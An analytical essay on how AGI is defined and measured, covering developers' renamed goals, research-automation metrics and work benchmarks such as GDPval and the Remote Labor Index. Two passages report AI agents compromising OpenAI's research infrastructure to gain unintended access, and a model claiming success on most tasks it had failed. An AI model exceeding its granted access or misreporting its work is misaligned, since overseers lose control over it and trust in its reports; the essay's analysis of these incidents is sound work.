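| Comparison group | Human workers | 90th percentile of professionals in 2025 |
| Threshold | All tasks | 90% of tasks in each occupation |
| Cost | Less than human workers | Up to five times human labour |
| What counts as arrival | Feasibility | A commercial system that most of the panel recognises as AGI |
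| Condition | No major disruption to science | The panel agrees before 2100 |
| When people answered | December 2024 | April and May 2026 |
| Date with a 50% chance | 2042 | 2050 |

Only the condition in the right-hand column can be removed with arithmetic, and removing it widens the gap from 8 years to about 15. Part or all of that gap could come from the differences in the other rows, so it doesn't show that the institute's panel is 15 years more pessimistic about AI.

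To make a date comparable with someone else's, a forecaster has to state each item in the table, including whether physical work counts, which people the system must beat, on what share of which tasks, and at what price. The forecaster also has to say who will decide whether the milestone has been reached, and whether the date assumes that it will be reached at all. For a group forecast, the forecaster also has to state how the answers were combined, because a median of individual dates and the midpoint of an averaged curve can be decades apart even when they come from the same people.

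## 2024 to 2026: Developers adopt other terms and other research goals

Between 2024 and 2026, developers gave the ambition of AGI other names and also set narrower goals, either of which could avoid the confusion over the term. Anthropic's chief executive wrote about "powerful AI", while Meta's chief executive and the head of Microsoft's AI division adopted the word superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic also began publishing figures on how much of their own research AI systems do. With most of the new terms, a claim of success is no easier to check than a claim to have built AGI. The research figures are far more specific, but each company produces its own.

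### "Powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, dislikes the term AGI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, he called it imprecise and complained of its "sci-fi baggage and hype". He preferred "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", and listed the properties he had in mind:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
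- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including video, a keyboard and the internet, and does all the resulting tasks better than the most capable humans in the world.
- It can work alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
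- The copies can work separately or together.

Amodei's comparison group is the most demanding of any definition so far, but his first two properties set different thresholds. The first requires superiority in "most" fields, and the second in every task that a person can do remotely. A system that surpassed the best biologists and mathematicians but edited videos less well than the best editors would have only the first property.

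The number of copies depends on hardware, so if two companies owned the same model, only the one with enough chips to run millions of copies would have powerful AI. Amodei wanted to estimate how the world might change in the five to ten years after such a system arrived, and the number of copies affects that, though it would be an odd criterion in a definition of intelligence. A million copies at ten times human speed could do as much thinking in an hour as ten million people. According to a footnote, the speed he specified was roughly that of 2024 AI systems, so developers had already met that part of the definition.

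Amodei's definition falls between the charter's, which counts physical work, and those that leave it out. It requires a powerful AI to be able to operate robots, but it doesn't require that anyone has built robots that can nurse a patient or lay a roof. Amodei also expected the physical world to slow such a system down, since even a very intelligent system would have to wait for cells to grow in a laboratory.

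Outsiders could check some of the properties Amodei lists. Mathematicians can verify the proof of an unsolved theorem, and an employer can see whether a system completes a week's work unaided. But people will disagree about whether a novel is "extremely good", and only the developer knows how many copies of the system its computers can run. Amodei did not name any tests or say who should decide.

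Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, object that the list confuses capability with power. Writing a difficult program is a capability, but ordering materials or giving people instructions also depends on what a system's owner allows it to do. The objection is partly right. Amodei's second property makes sense as a capability, because an examiner can test a model's ability to order materials without giving it a company's credit card. But he writes that the system "has" these interfaces, which leaves it unclear whether a model would qualify if its owner kept it offline.

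Amodei used the same definition of powerful AI in 2024 and in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, so his forecasts can be compared. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In the later essay, as Fortune (2026) reported, he thought it could arrive within one to two years, or by early 2027 to early 2028. His earliest date had slipped by about a year. Forecasts can't be compared this way if a company changes its definition between them.

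### Superintelligence, and the companies that kept "AGI"

Meta and Microsoft adopted a more ambitious term, "superintelligence". In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. In November Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". The adjectives describe whom the technology should serve, but they don't specify how capable it has to be.

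Narayanan and Kapoor use superintelligence in its usual strong sense, for systems that far exceed human abilities "on any conceivable task". Under almost any definition of AGI, a company would have to build AGI before it could build such a system, so superintelligence was the higher threshold when OpenAI and Microsoft discussed putting it in their contract. As a slogan, though, the word is convenient for companies because it shifts attention from the disputed question of whether AGI already exists to a goal that few people think anyone has reached.

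Google DeepMind has kept the term AGI. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, has described AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities. Legg has distinguished a "minimal" AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can, from a full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition. A system as able as a typical adult in everything would meet Legg's minimal standard but fall short of Hassabis's if "all" includes the abilities of the best physicists and composers. DeepMind's cognitive framework of March 2026, which uses a sample of ordinary adults, is closer to the minimal version. None of these standards requires the kind of physical work that the charter covers.

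Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". At the time, OpenAI was still refusing to give up a contract clause that depended on the term. By September 2026 he was calling it an "irrelevant marketing term".

In his principles of April 2026, published the day before the two companies amended that contract, Altman uses the term without defining it. He also warns against a handful of companies controlling "superintelligence" and sets the goal of putting "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible, without defining those terms either. If all three terms mean the same thing, OpenAI has promised to distribute its most powerful technology widely, but if superintelligence is something beyond truly general AI, the goal covers only the weaker technology.

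heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasts the principles with the 2018 charter and finds less in them about AGI and more about power. Altman also promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". By that standard he should have explained why the charter's promise to assist a rival was missing.

OpenAI kept using the term. Earlier in 2026, Altman said at a summit in New Delhi that AGI "feels pretty close at this point", according to Mint, an Indian business newspaper. OpenAI (2026) still stated its mission in terms of AGI in its June public policy agenda. However, the company's recent statements gave outsiders less to test its predictions about AGI against.

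### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI was much more precise about its research goals. In the autumn of 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a livestream that he expected AI systems to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028. The Information singled out the prediction for being so specific. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that by March 2026 a fully automated researcher had become OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years. The goal brought together the company's work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

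On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue and whether to deploy systems. This definition improves on the charter's by covering one kind of work, giving a rough length for the tasks and stating what people still do.

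However, the goal sets no required success rate, so a system "can" carry out such tasks whether it succeeds one time in five or nine times in ten. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July, but that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Those tasks are at most one working day long, while the goal included tasks of several days.

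OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it could make the agents look better than they are. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 tasks, 400 have clear outcomes, and agents succeed at 300 of those. The published success rate would be 75%. If the agents succeeded at only 40% of the other 600, the true rate would be 54%.

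By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use, was using the agents enough each day to cost a customer more than $600. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Researchers were also running more experiments, but OpenAI had more computing power too, so the agents don't account for the whole increase. OpenAI cautions that such figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. For example, an agent that runs all night to fix a bug a colleague could have fixed in ten minutes adds a full day to the total.

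The second goal is less specific than the first. By March 2028, OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). It does not specify how much supervision the system may need or how large the advances must be. If OpenAI announces success in 2028, people outside the company will have the same difficulty checking the claim as they would with AGI, though over a smaller range of abilities.

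### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a different kind of measure, the R&D Automation Index. It gives the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude does at each level of a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research group. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the scale as running from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI does everything from identifying the problem to deploying the solution. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

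In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

| | OpenAI's research intern | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the result | Reached or not reached | Share of work at each level |
| Work covered | Well-defined AI research tasks | The company's measured AI research and development |
| Human role | Directing the work | Supervising it, at AL4 |
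| Result | Reached by September 2026 | 26% at AL4 in August 2026 |
| Evidence | Agent use, code, experiments and success rates | Internal records, including Slack messages |
| Who made the measurement | OpenAI | Anthropic |

As in the charter, the share of work is unclear without a unit, and Mint's account doesn't include one. If Claude leads 26 one-hour tasks and people lead 74 ten-hour tasks, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but about 3% of the hours.

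The rise from under 1% to 26% is also hard to interpret, because small gains can push many tasks over the same threshold. Suppose Claude could do 45% of each of 100 tasks from a high-level prompt in February and 55% in August. If "most" means more than half, the share of tasks at AL4 would jump from zero to 100%, although Claude's ability had improved by only ten percentage points. Claude could also improve a great deal within AL3 without changing the headline figure.

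If AI does a fraction *f* of the work, measured by time, instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes 1 / (1 − *f*) times as fast. Leading 26% of the work would therefore make research about 1.35 times as fast, rather than 1.26 times. Help with AL3 tasks would raise the figure, and time spent supervising Claude or waiting for computers would lower it. OpenAI similarly says of its own figures that as agents take over some tasks, the ones that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

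Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, explains that public benchmarks measure what models can do but not how much AI is speeding up AI development, so developers have to provide that evidence themselves. Developers also have an interest in the result, because a high figure may impress investors or alarm regulators, and a company may want either. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

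Outside review can find weaknesses in a developer's evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's earlier report on the risks of automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The reviewers thought a survey about model use gave little evidence of the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the way it divided up the questions. They also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it. Their criticism did not concern the index, but the index also depends on internal evidence.

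Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own employees. Those evaluators could independently rate a sample of the same work. Readers could also compare companies, because OpenAI sorted its agents' work with another Epoch AI scheme, which divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. If both companies reported the level of automation in each phase, readers could see whether AI was choosing research directions or only carrying them out. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, but this is uncertain evidence of how much planning they did, because cancelling a project takes far fewer words than debugging one.

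### Did a definition end OpenAI's video project?

OpenAI's decision to give up video generation is the best recent case for examining whether a company's definition of AGI determines what it builds, because Brockman explained the decision at length in an April 2026 interview with Alex Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. People often assume that the definition does determine this, so that if OpenAI defines AGI by valuable work, it will neglect whatever doesn't look like work.

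Brockman's main reason was a shortage of computing power. He said OpenAI would not have enough even for the two possible products it had ranked highest, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems for people. The Sora video models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI found it very hard to pursue both. It kept image generation, which is built on GPT, and continued the Sora research for use in robotics. He also said the debate about how far text models could go was over: "it is going to go to AGI".

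Brockman connected the decision to AGI through a belief about which technology leads there. He did not mention the charter's definition or say that video generation had too little economic value. It is an inference that the definition influenced the decision, and other explanations fit equally well. A company short of chips would probably favour products that businesses pay for, however it defined AGI. The charter's definition also would not explain a focus on work at a computer well, because it counts physical work, and Brockman described robotics as still somewhat in the research phase.

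The paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues, makes the stronger claim that the economic definition "helps guide the engineering decisions of OpenAI", but gives no example of a decision that it changed. Establishing this would require internal documents showing that a project gained or lost resources because of the definition. There is better evidence that narrow goals steer research, since OpenAI reorganised several lines of work around the automated researcher. But the research may have shaped the goal instead. AI agents were already good at programming, and a company whose systems program well might choose research automation as its goal.

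### The case against AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating AGI as their overall goal, even if its definition improves. They identify six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals, that the focus on AGI makes worse, though it isn't their only cause.

Three of the traps come from vagueness. The shared word creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. A vague aim also supports bad science, because it makes it hard to tell what an experiment was supposed to test. If a team tries a useless new method on 20 independent benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team can then present any such result as a step towards AGI. Researchers also build up what the paper calls generality debt when they rely on a tool's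 flexibility to postpone decisions. For example, a developer who promises a system for every purpose can put off deciding which mistakes would be acceptable in a hospital.

One could reply that better definitions and methods would solve these problems. The team with 20 benchmarks could announce in advance which one mattered, whatever its goal. DeepMind's levels separate several questions that people used to confuse, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with largely avoiding the first trap. Postponing decisions can also help. Brockman points out that speech, images, science and programming now all come from one technology. Researchers might never have built it if they had been required to specify every use beforehand.

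The other three traps concern who chooses the goal and why. Researchers may present AGI as a purely technical aim when it contains political and ethical choices. They may adopt a goal because of money, luck or fashion. The paper calls this a goal lottery and gives the charter's emphasis on economic value as an example. The people the technology will affect also have little say, partly because very few organisations can afford the computing power.

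These objections are harder to answer, but they apply equally to the goals that have replaced AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic did not hold a public consultation before deciding to automate AI research, and a specific research goal can still mainly serve the company that chose it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore recommend not only specific goals but also that researchers pursue many goals at once, with computing power spread more evenly among them, and involve other disciplines and affected communities in choosing them.

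This proposal would give up some of the advantages of a shared long-term target. Brockman told Kantrowitz that efforts in random directions cancel each other out, while a company that aligns them can make progress. In 2012, Adams and colleagues settled on a distant goal because they had no agreed measure, and still found it useful. Such a goal can also justify work that no short-term measure would reward. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a common goal can be crucial in some circumstances, and mention the climate crisis. But AGI has no equivalent of climate policy's target in degrees, which anyone can check against temperature measurements.

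The paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings" as a unifying goal, if researchers must have one. That is a better goal than AGI, but it is even vaguer, and every company already claims to pursue it. The paper makes a good case against judging research by its progress towards AGI, but a weaker one against letting researchers with different methods share a distant goal.

### Is AGI a milestone at all?

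Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that reaching AGI would not be an important event. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, and whose success had immediate consequences. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because no particular level of ability makes a sudden difference, and new technology affects the economy only as people adopt it, which can take decades. Whether a system transforms the world depends on what people later do with it, so they conclude that anyone who defines AGI by such effects can recognise it only in retrospect.

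For the same reason, they consider it a category error to test in a laboratory whether a system meets the charter's definition. A medical researcher runs trials on people. If society never lets an AI system do that on its own, the system can't do the researcher's job, however capable it is. This argument is good for whole jobs but less convincing for tasks, because an examiner can still compare an AI system's trial design or statistical analysis with a human expert's.

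Their claim that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses was wrong when they made it in May 2025, because a declaration by OpenAI's board could then have ended Microsoft's access to later models. Agreements often attach consequences to a threshold in a gradual process, as the law does when it lets people vote at 18. Such a threshold can be useful even if nothing else changes when someone crosses it, provided that everyone can tell where it is. People have usually been unable to tell where the threshold for AGI is.

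They also expect people to control capable systems by limiting the systems' power, and think businesses will have strong incentives to do so. Events in July 2026 weaken that argument. OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down the service it used for training. The agents had gained access that nobody intended to give them. Capability and power are still different, but a sufficiently capable system may be able to acquire some of the power its owner withheld.

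Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI systems will improve themselves at an ever-increasing rate, but they admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems in case it happens. They say definitions of AGI would not provide that warning, because a system could be AGI without being close to improving itself, or the reverse. For example, a system might automate most AI research but be unable to drive a lorry or remember a patient. OpenAI's success rates and Anthropic's index are early attempts to directly measure AI systems' ability to improve themselves, and outsiders cannot yet reproduce either.

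## 2025 and 2026: Tests of economically valuable work

The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about automated research cover one kind of work inside one company. In the autumn of 2025, researchers released two broader tests of paid work, which OpenAI's charter uses to define AGI. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best system matched or beat a professional in 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released a few weeks later, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects. Someone who took each figure as the share of valuable work that AI could do would conclude from GDPval that AGI was close, and from the Remote Labor Index that it was far off.

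### How GDPval works

OpenAI used economic statistics to choose the work for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of American GDP, then picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. This gave 44 occupations, which together earned about $3 trillion a year. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The tasks came from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and OpenAI used its model GPT-4o to classify each one as digital or not.

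Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote test tasks based on work they had done. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the finished product the professional made, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. Reviewers checked each task five times on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published scores come from 220 of them, five for each occupation.

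To grade a system, another professional from the same occupation looks at the request and ranks the competing products without being told who made them. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI system wins or ties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, which the paper describes as "just over half the tasks" although it is slightly under half. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, scored 39.0%, and the older GPT-4o scored 12.5%.

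Two professional graders who judged the same product agreed only about 71% of the time. Graders could also sometimes guess which product came from a machine, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

GDPval leaves out physical work, along with tasks that require talking to other people, using proprietary software or knowing things that nobody has written down. A few of its tasks took professionals weeks, but half of the 220 took five hours or less. Each request also includes all the information needed for the task, whereas employees often have to work out where to find data or how to approach a problem before doing the rest of the job. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length and left it to work these things out.

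### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from freelance work instead of national statistics. They hired 358 people through Upwork, a freelancing website, and bought projects they had already finished, paying $41 per project on average. They added some projects from elsewhere online. After cleaning, they had 240 projects, including 3D animation, architecture, game development, audio editing and data analysis. Each has a brief, any files the client supplied and the finished work.

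Each project's price is what the professional reported it cost. The median was $200, the average was about $630, and the total was $143,991. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, so they probably understate what the work would cost now.

Three evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI system's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. Manus, a commercial AI agent, had the highest rate at 2.5%, or about six projects. The rate was 2.1% for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.7% for GPT-5 and 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

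Many of the failures were obvious. About 18% of the AI systems' submissions contained corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and in some architectural projects the house looked different from one view to the next.

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher rate is not strong evidence of greater reliability, because agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI systems produce better work.

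Scores have risen quickly since then. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July 2026 that the best automation rate had reached 16.1% of projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved that rate, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on the other

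Researchers ran GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on both tests, so better models can't explain the higher scores on GDPval.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Professionals in 44 occupations | Mostly freelancers on Upwork |
| Tasks behind the scores | 220 | 240 |
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
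| Average time to judge one result | 109 minutes | 11 minutes |
| What counts as success | A professional rates the AI's work as equal or better | A reasonable client would accept the AI's work |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Best system at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The different standards of success probably account for little of the gap. The Remote Labor Index's standard is more lenient in some cases, because a result of slightly lower quality than the professional's can still pass if it fulfils the brief and a client would accept it. On GDPval, a usable report loses if the professional's report is better.

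OpenAI's data suggest how much more lenient an acceptance standard could be. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to re-rate a sample of GPT-5's losses. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, 23% as better than the human's work, and the rest, about half, as acceptable but weaker. If all of GPT-5's wins were usable too, about 82% of its work on GDPval was good enough to use (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71). Applying an acceptance standard to GDPval would therefore have widened the gap with the Remote Labor Index. The two groups of judges may have had different ideas of what is acceptable, but not different enough to account for the gap between 82% and 1.7%.

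Project length matters more. GPT-5's win rate on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, and a 29-hour project is roughly four average GDPval tasks in a row. If GPT-5 had a 39% chance of success in each part, and any failure spoiled the whole project, it would complete 0.39⁴, or about 2%, of such projects. That is close to its actual score, but the match is partly luck, because a few very long projects pull up the average length. Half of the freelance projects took 11.5 hours or less. If each of those were as hard as two GDPval tasks, GPT-5 would have completed about 15% of them, or nearly 8% of all the projects.

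The rest of the gap probably comes from the kind of work and the files it requires. GDPval includes some video, audio and design work, but many of its tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a presentation. The Remote Labor Index has far more work that people have to watch, listen to or view from several angles. Mazeika and colleagues found that AI systems often failed because they could not check such work and correct their mistakes. The systems did best at editing audio, generating images, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

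Neither sample is neutral. Mazeika and colleagues began with all 64 of Upwork's categories and ended with projects from 23. They left out back-end programming, which AI systems are relatively good at, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. They also left out tutoring and project management, which require dealing with clients and colleagues and might have lowered the scores.

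### Can either score be read as a share of valuable work?

Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index measures the share of economically valuable work at which a system outperforms people. If "most" means more than half, the threshold is 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.4 percentage points below that on GDPval in 2025, while the best Remote Labor Index score as of July 2026 would have to triple to reach it.

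OpenAI chose GDPval's 44 occupations from a list of 761, after setting aside catch-all categories, and none of the 44 is mainly physical. Within the chosen occupations, the smaller set covers only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks, or 14%. Patwardhan and colleagues emphasise that GDPval covers most of O*NET's broad work activities, and the smaller set does include 26 of the 41.

GDPval's headline score also counts ties as successes, while the charter requires a system to outperform people. And a share of comparisons is different from a share of work. Suppose one system wins half of its comparisons on every task, and another wins all its comparisons on half the tasks and none on the rest. Both score 50%, but the second outperforms professionals on half the tasks, while the first only matches them on every task.

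Weighting can also change the result. OpenAI used wages to choose the occupations, but each occupation contributes five tasks to the score regardless of its workers' total earnings. The Remote Labor Index shows how large the effect of weighting can be. Mazeika and colleagues counted the completed projects and also added up their prices. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were mostly cheap ones, so it earned only $1,720 of the possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

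Both groups of researchers are more careful than many people who quote their scores. Patwardhan and colleagues call GDPval a limited first sample of knowledge work. Mazeika and colleagues write that a system with a perfect score on their test could still do worse than people at the kinds of remote work it leaves out.

### Agents' Last Exam

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to cover more fields with a much larger test, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). They worked with more than 250 experts to collect 1,490 tasks from 55 fields. By their count, GDPval covers 16 of those fields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. The experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. AI systems taking the test can use the same professional software as the experts, but they often write their own scripts instead. The researchers left out industries whose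 main work isn't digital.

Computer programs do most of the grading, which makes the test cheaper to repeat but limits the tasks it can include. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody can check the answer objectively. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original, but game designers earn their living mainly by making new games.

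The public tasks fall into three groups of increasing difficulty. In the June 2026 paper, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had the best overall result:

| Group | Tasks completed in full | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 0% | 11.2% |

It completed 24.0% of all the tasks. The second column shows how much the result depends on partial credit. A tax return that is two-thirds right would raise the average score even though the taxpayer could not file it.

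OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported scores on Agents' Last Exam of 59.3% for Astra and 55.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI did not say whether these were full-completion rates or average scores, so the rise from 24.0% to 59.3% may overstate progress. The announcement also reported 48.7% for Claude Fable 5. In the paper, that model completed 22.0% of tasks in full, and its average score across the three groups works out to about 40%. OpenAI's figures therefore look more like averages with partial credit, though a different harness could also have raised them.

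### AutomationBench

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) comes from Zapier, whose software connects other companies' business applications. It contains more than 1,200 tasks in sales, marketing, operations, customer support, finance and human resources. In one, a video call and a calendar event overlap, and the system has to find the company rules on which meeting takes priority, rename the lower-priority one and post a summary for colleagues. A program then checks whether the right data ended up in the right applications. The benchmark gives no partial credit, because businesses "do not want partially completed workflows".

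Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in April 2026, at 9.9%. In September, OpenAI reported scores of 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, and 18.1% for its own previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Zapier's official ranking uses private tasks, which are harder than the 600 public ones, so scores from the two sets can't be compared directly. OpenAI does not specify which set it used. Other researchers test on the public tasks, as in *AssetForge* (2026), which proposes a way to create training tasks for business agents.

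Astra's 41.4% and Opus 4.7's 9.9% are useful for comparing the two systems, but they don't measure how much office administration AI can do. Zapier based the tasks on workflows that customers had complained about. It had AI models turn them into fictional cases, then made the easy ones harder by adding irrelevant records, misleading names and rules that override other rules. On a separate set of simple tasks, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. A test maker can get almost any score by choosing how hard to make the tasks, so a score can measure a share of all work only if the tasks are a fair sample of it.

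Shepard and Salimans also recorded what the systems reported about their own work. Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of its failed attempts, or about 65% of all its attempts. Even if it also reported every real success, only about one in eight of its reports of success was true. Tasks this hard exaggerate the problem, but an employer who has to check every result saves much less than one who can trust the system's reports.

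### Test scores and economic output

The cost of checking helps explain why large gains on tests can produce small gains in output. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate how long a task takes if a professional tries an AI system once, reviews the result and does the work personally if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

*M* is the time the system takes, *R* the time for the review, *w* the system's win rate and *H* the time the professional would need alone. The review takes 109 minutes on average, and the professional would need 404 minutes to do the work alone. GPT-5 produces its answer in four or five minutes, about 90 times as fast as the professional. But with the review and a win rate of 39%, the whole process takes about 360 minutes, which makes the professional 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With GPT-4o, the professional is slower than working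 alone.

On these figures, a system as fast as GPT-5 must win about 28% of the time to save any time. Even one that always wins would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast if the review still took 109 minutes. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because people learn to give better instructions and review faster. But it leaves out the damage from disastrous mistakes that the reviewer misses.

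Programming provides evidence from actual use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. The programmers had already adopted AI, so slow adoption can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that writing code is only part of producing software. If coding had been about 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. But more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding, and some of the additional code may have been of little use.

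Sun and colleagues argue that the gap between AI's test results and its economic effect is "largely an evaluation problem", because popular tests don't include enough long, realistic work. This explains part of the gap, but better tests would not remove the time spent on reviews or speed up the other stages of a project. They also suggest that a system able to pass their exam would be good enough for industry to adopt, but adoption also depends on law, habit and trust.

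Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks ability. In the economic model in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026), capability limits the share of tasks that machines could take over, and adoption moves gradually towards that limit. The evidence is stronger where buyers can switch easily. A hospital may have legal reasons not to use a system that works well, but someone buying a logo for $200 could switch to an AI system the same afternoon. If clients kept paying freelancers for logos for years, that would count against the claim that AI could do the job.

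Output statistics can also miss benefits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gave American consumers $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they paid for it, a surplus that GDP does not include. According to the report, nearly 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years, faster than people adopted the personal computer or the internet. This rapid adoption of AI as a tool is not evidence that employers can hand whole jobs over to it.

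In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness. But high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained. Before the test begins, someone has already spoken to the client, decided what the work should achieve and collected the files.

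Rare mistakes also matter more in a job than in a test. Professionals rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures on GDPval as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. These made up a little under 2% of everything it produced. In a test, they lower the score no more than badly formatted slides do, but at this rate a job that involves 200 pieces of work a year would have three or four of them. People make catastrophic mistakes too, so a fair comparison would also need their rate.

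### What a test of the charter's definition would need

A test that could decide whether a system meets the charter's definition would have to draw its tasks from all paid work, including physical work. Including physical work would be easier than it seems, because examiners could record a failure on every physical task for a system without a body. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) has the widest sample so far, with more than 6,000 tasks from the O*NET database and over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, but it includes only tasks that a language model could attempt in text. It found that AI improves gradually across many tasks, with few sudden jumps in particular areas. If that continues, a system could stay close to the threshold for some time, and small choices in test design would decide whether it passed.

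The examiners could make each task's chance of being picked proportional to the wages people earn from it. The unweighted percentage of tasks a system passes would then estimate the share of work it can do, measured by value. With 220 tasks, as in GDPval, the margin of error is up to about 7 percentage points either way, so a system would need to score roughly 57% to be convincingly above half. With 1,000 tasks, the margin falls to about 3 points.

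A large developer could afford such a test. GDPval's method uses nine comparisons per task, each requiring an estimated $86 of a professional's time. Grading five tasks for each of the 761 occupations would therefore cost about $3 million per system tested. Writing the tasks would add to this, and graders are probably paid more than the median wages used in the estimate.

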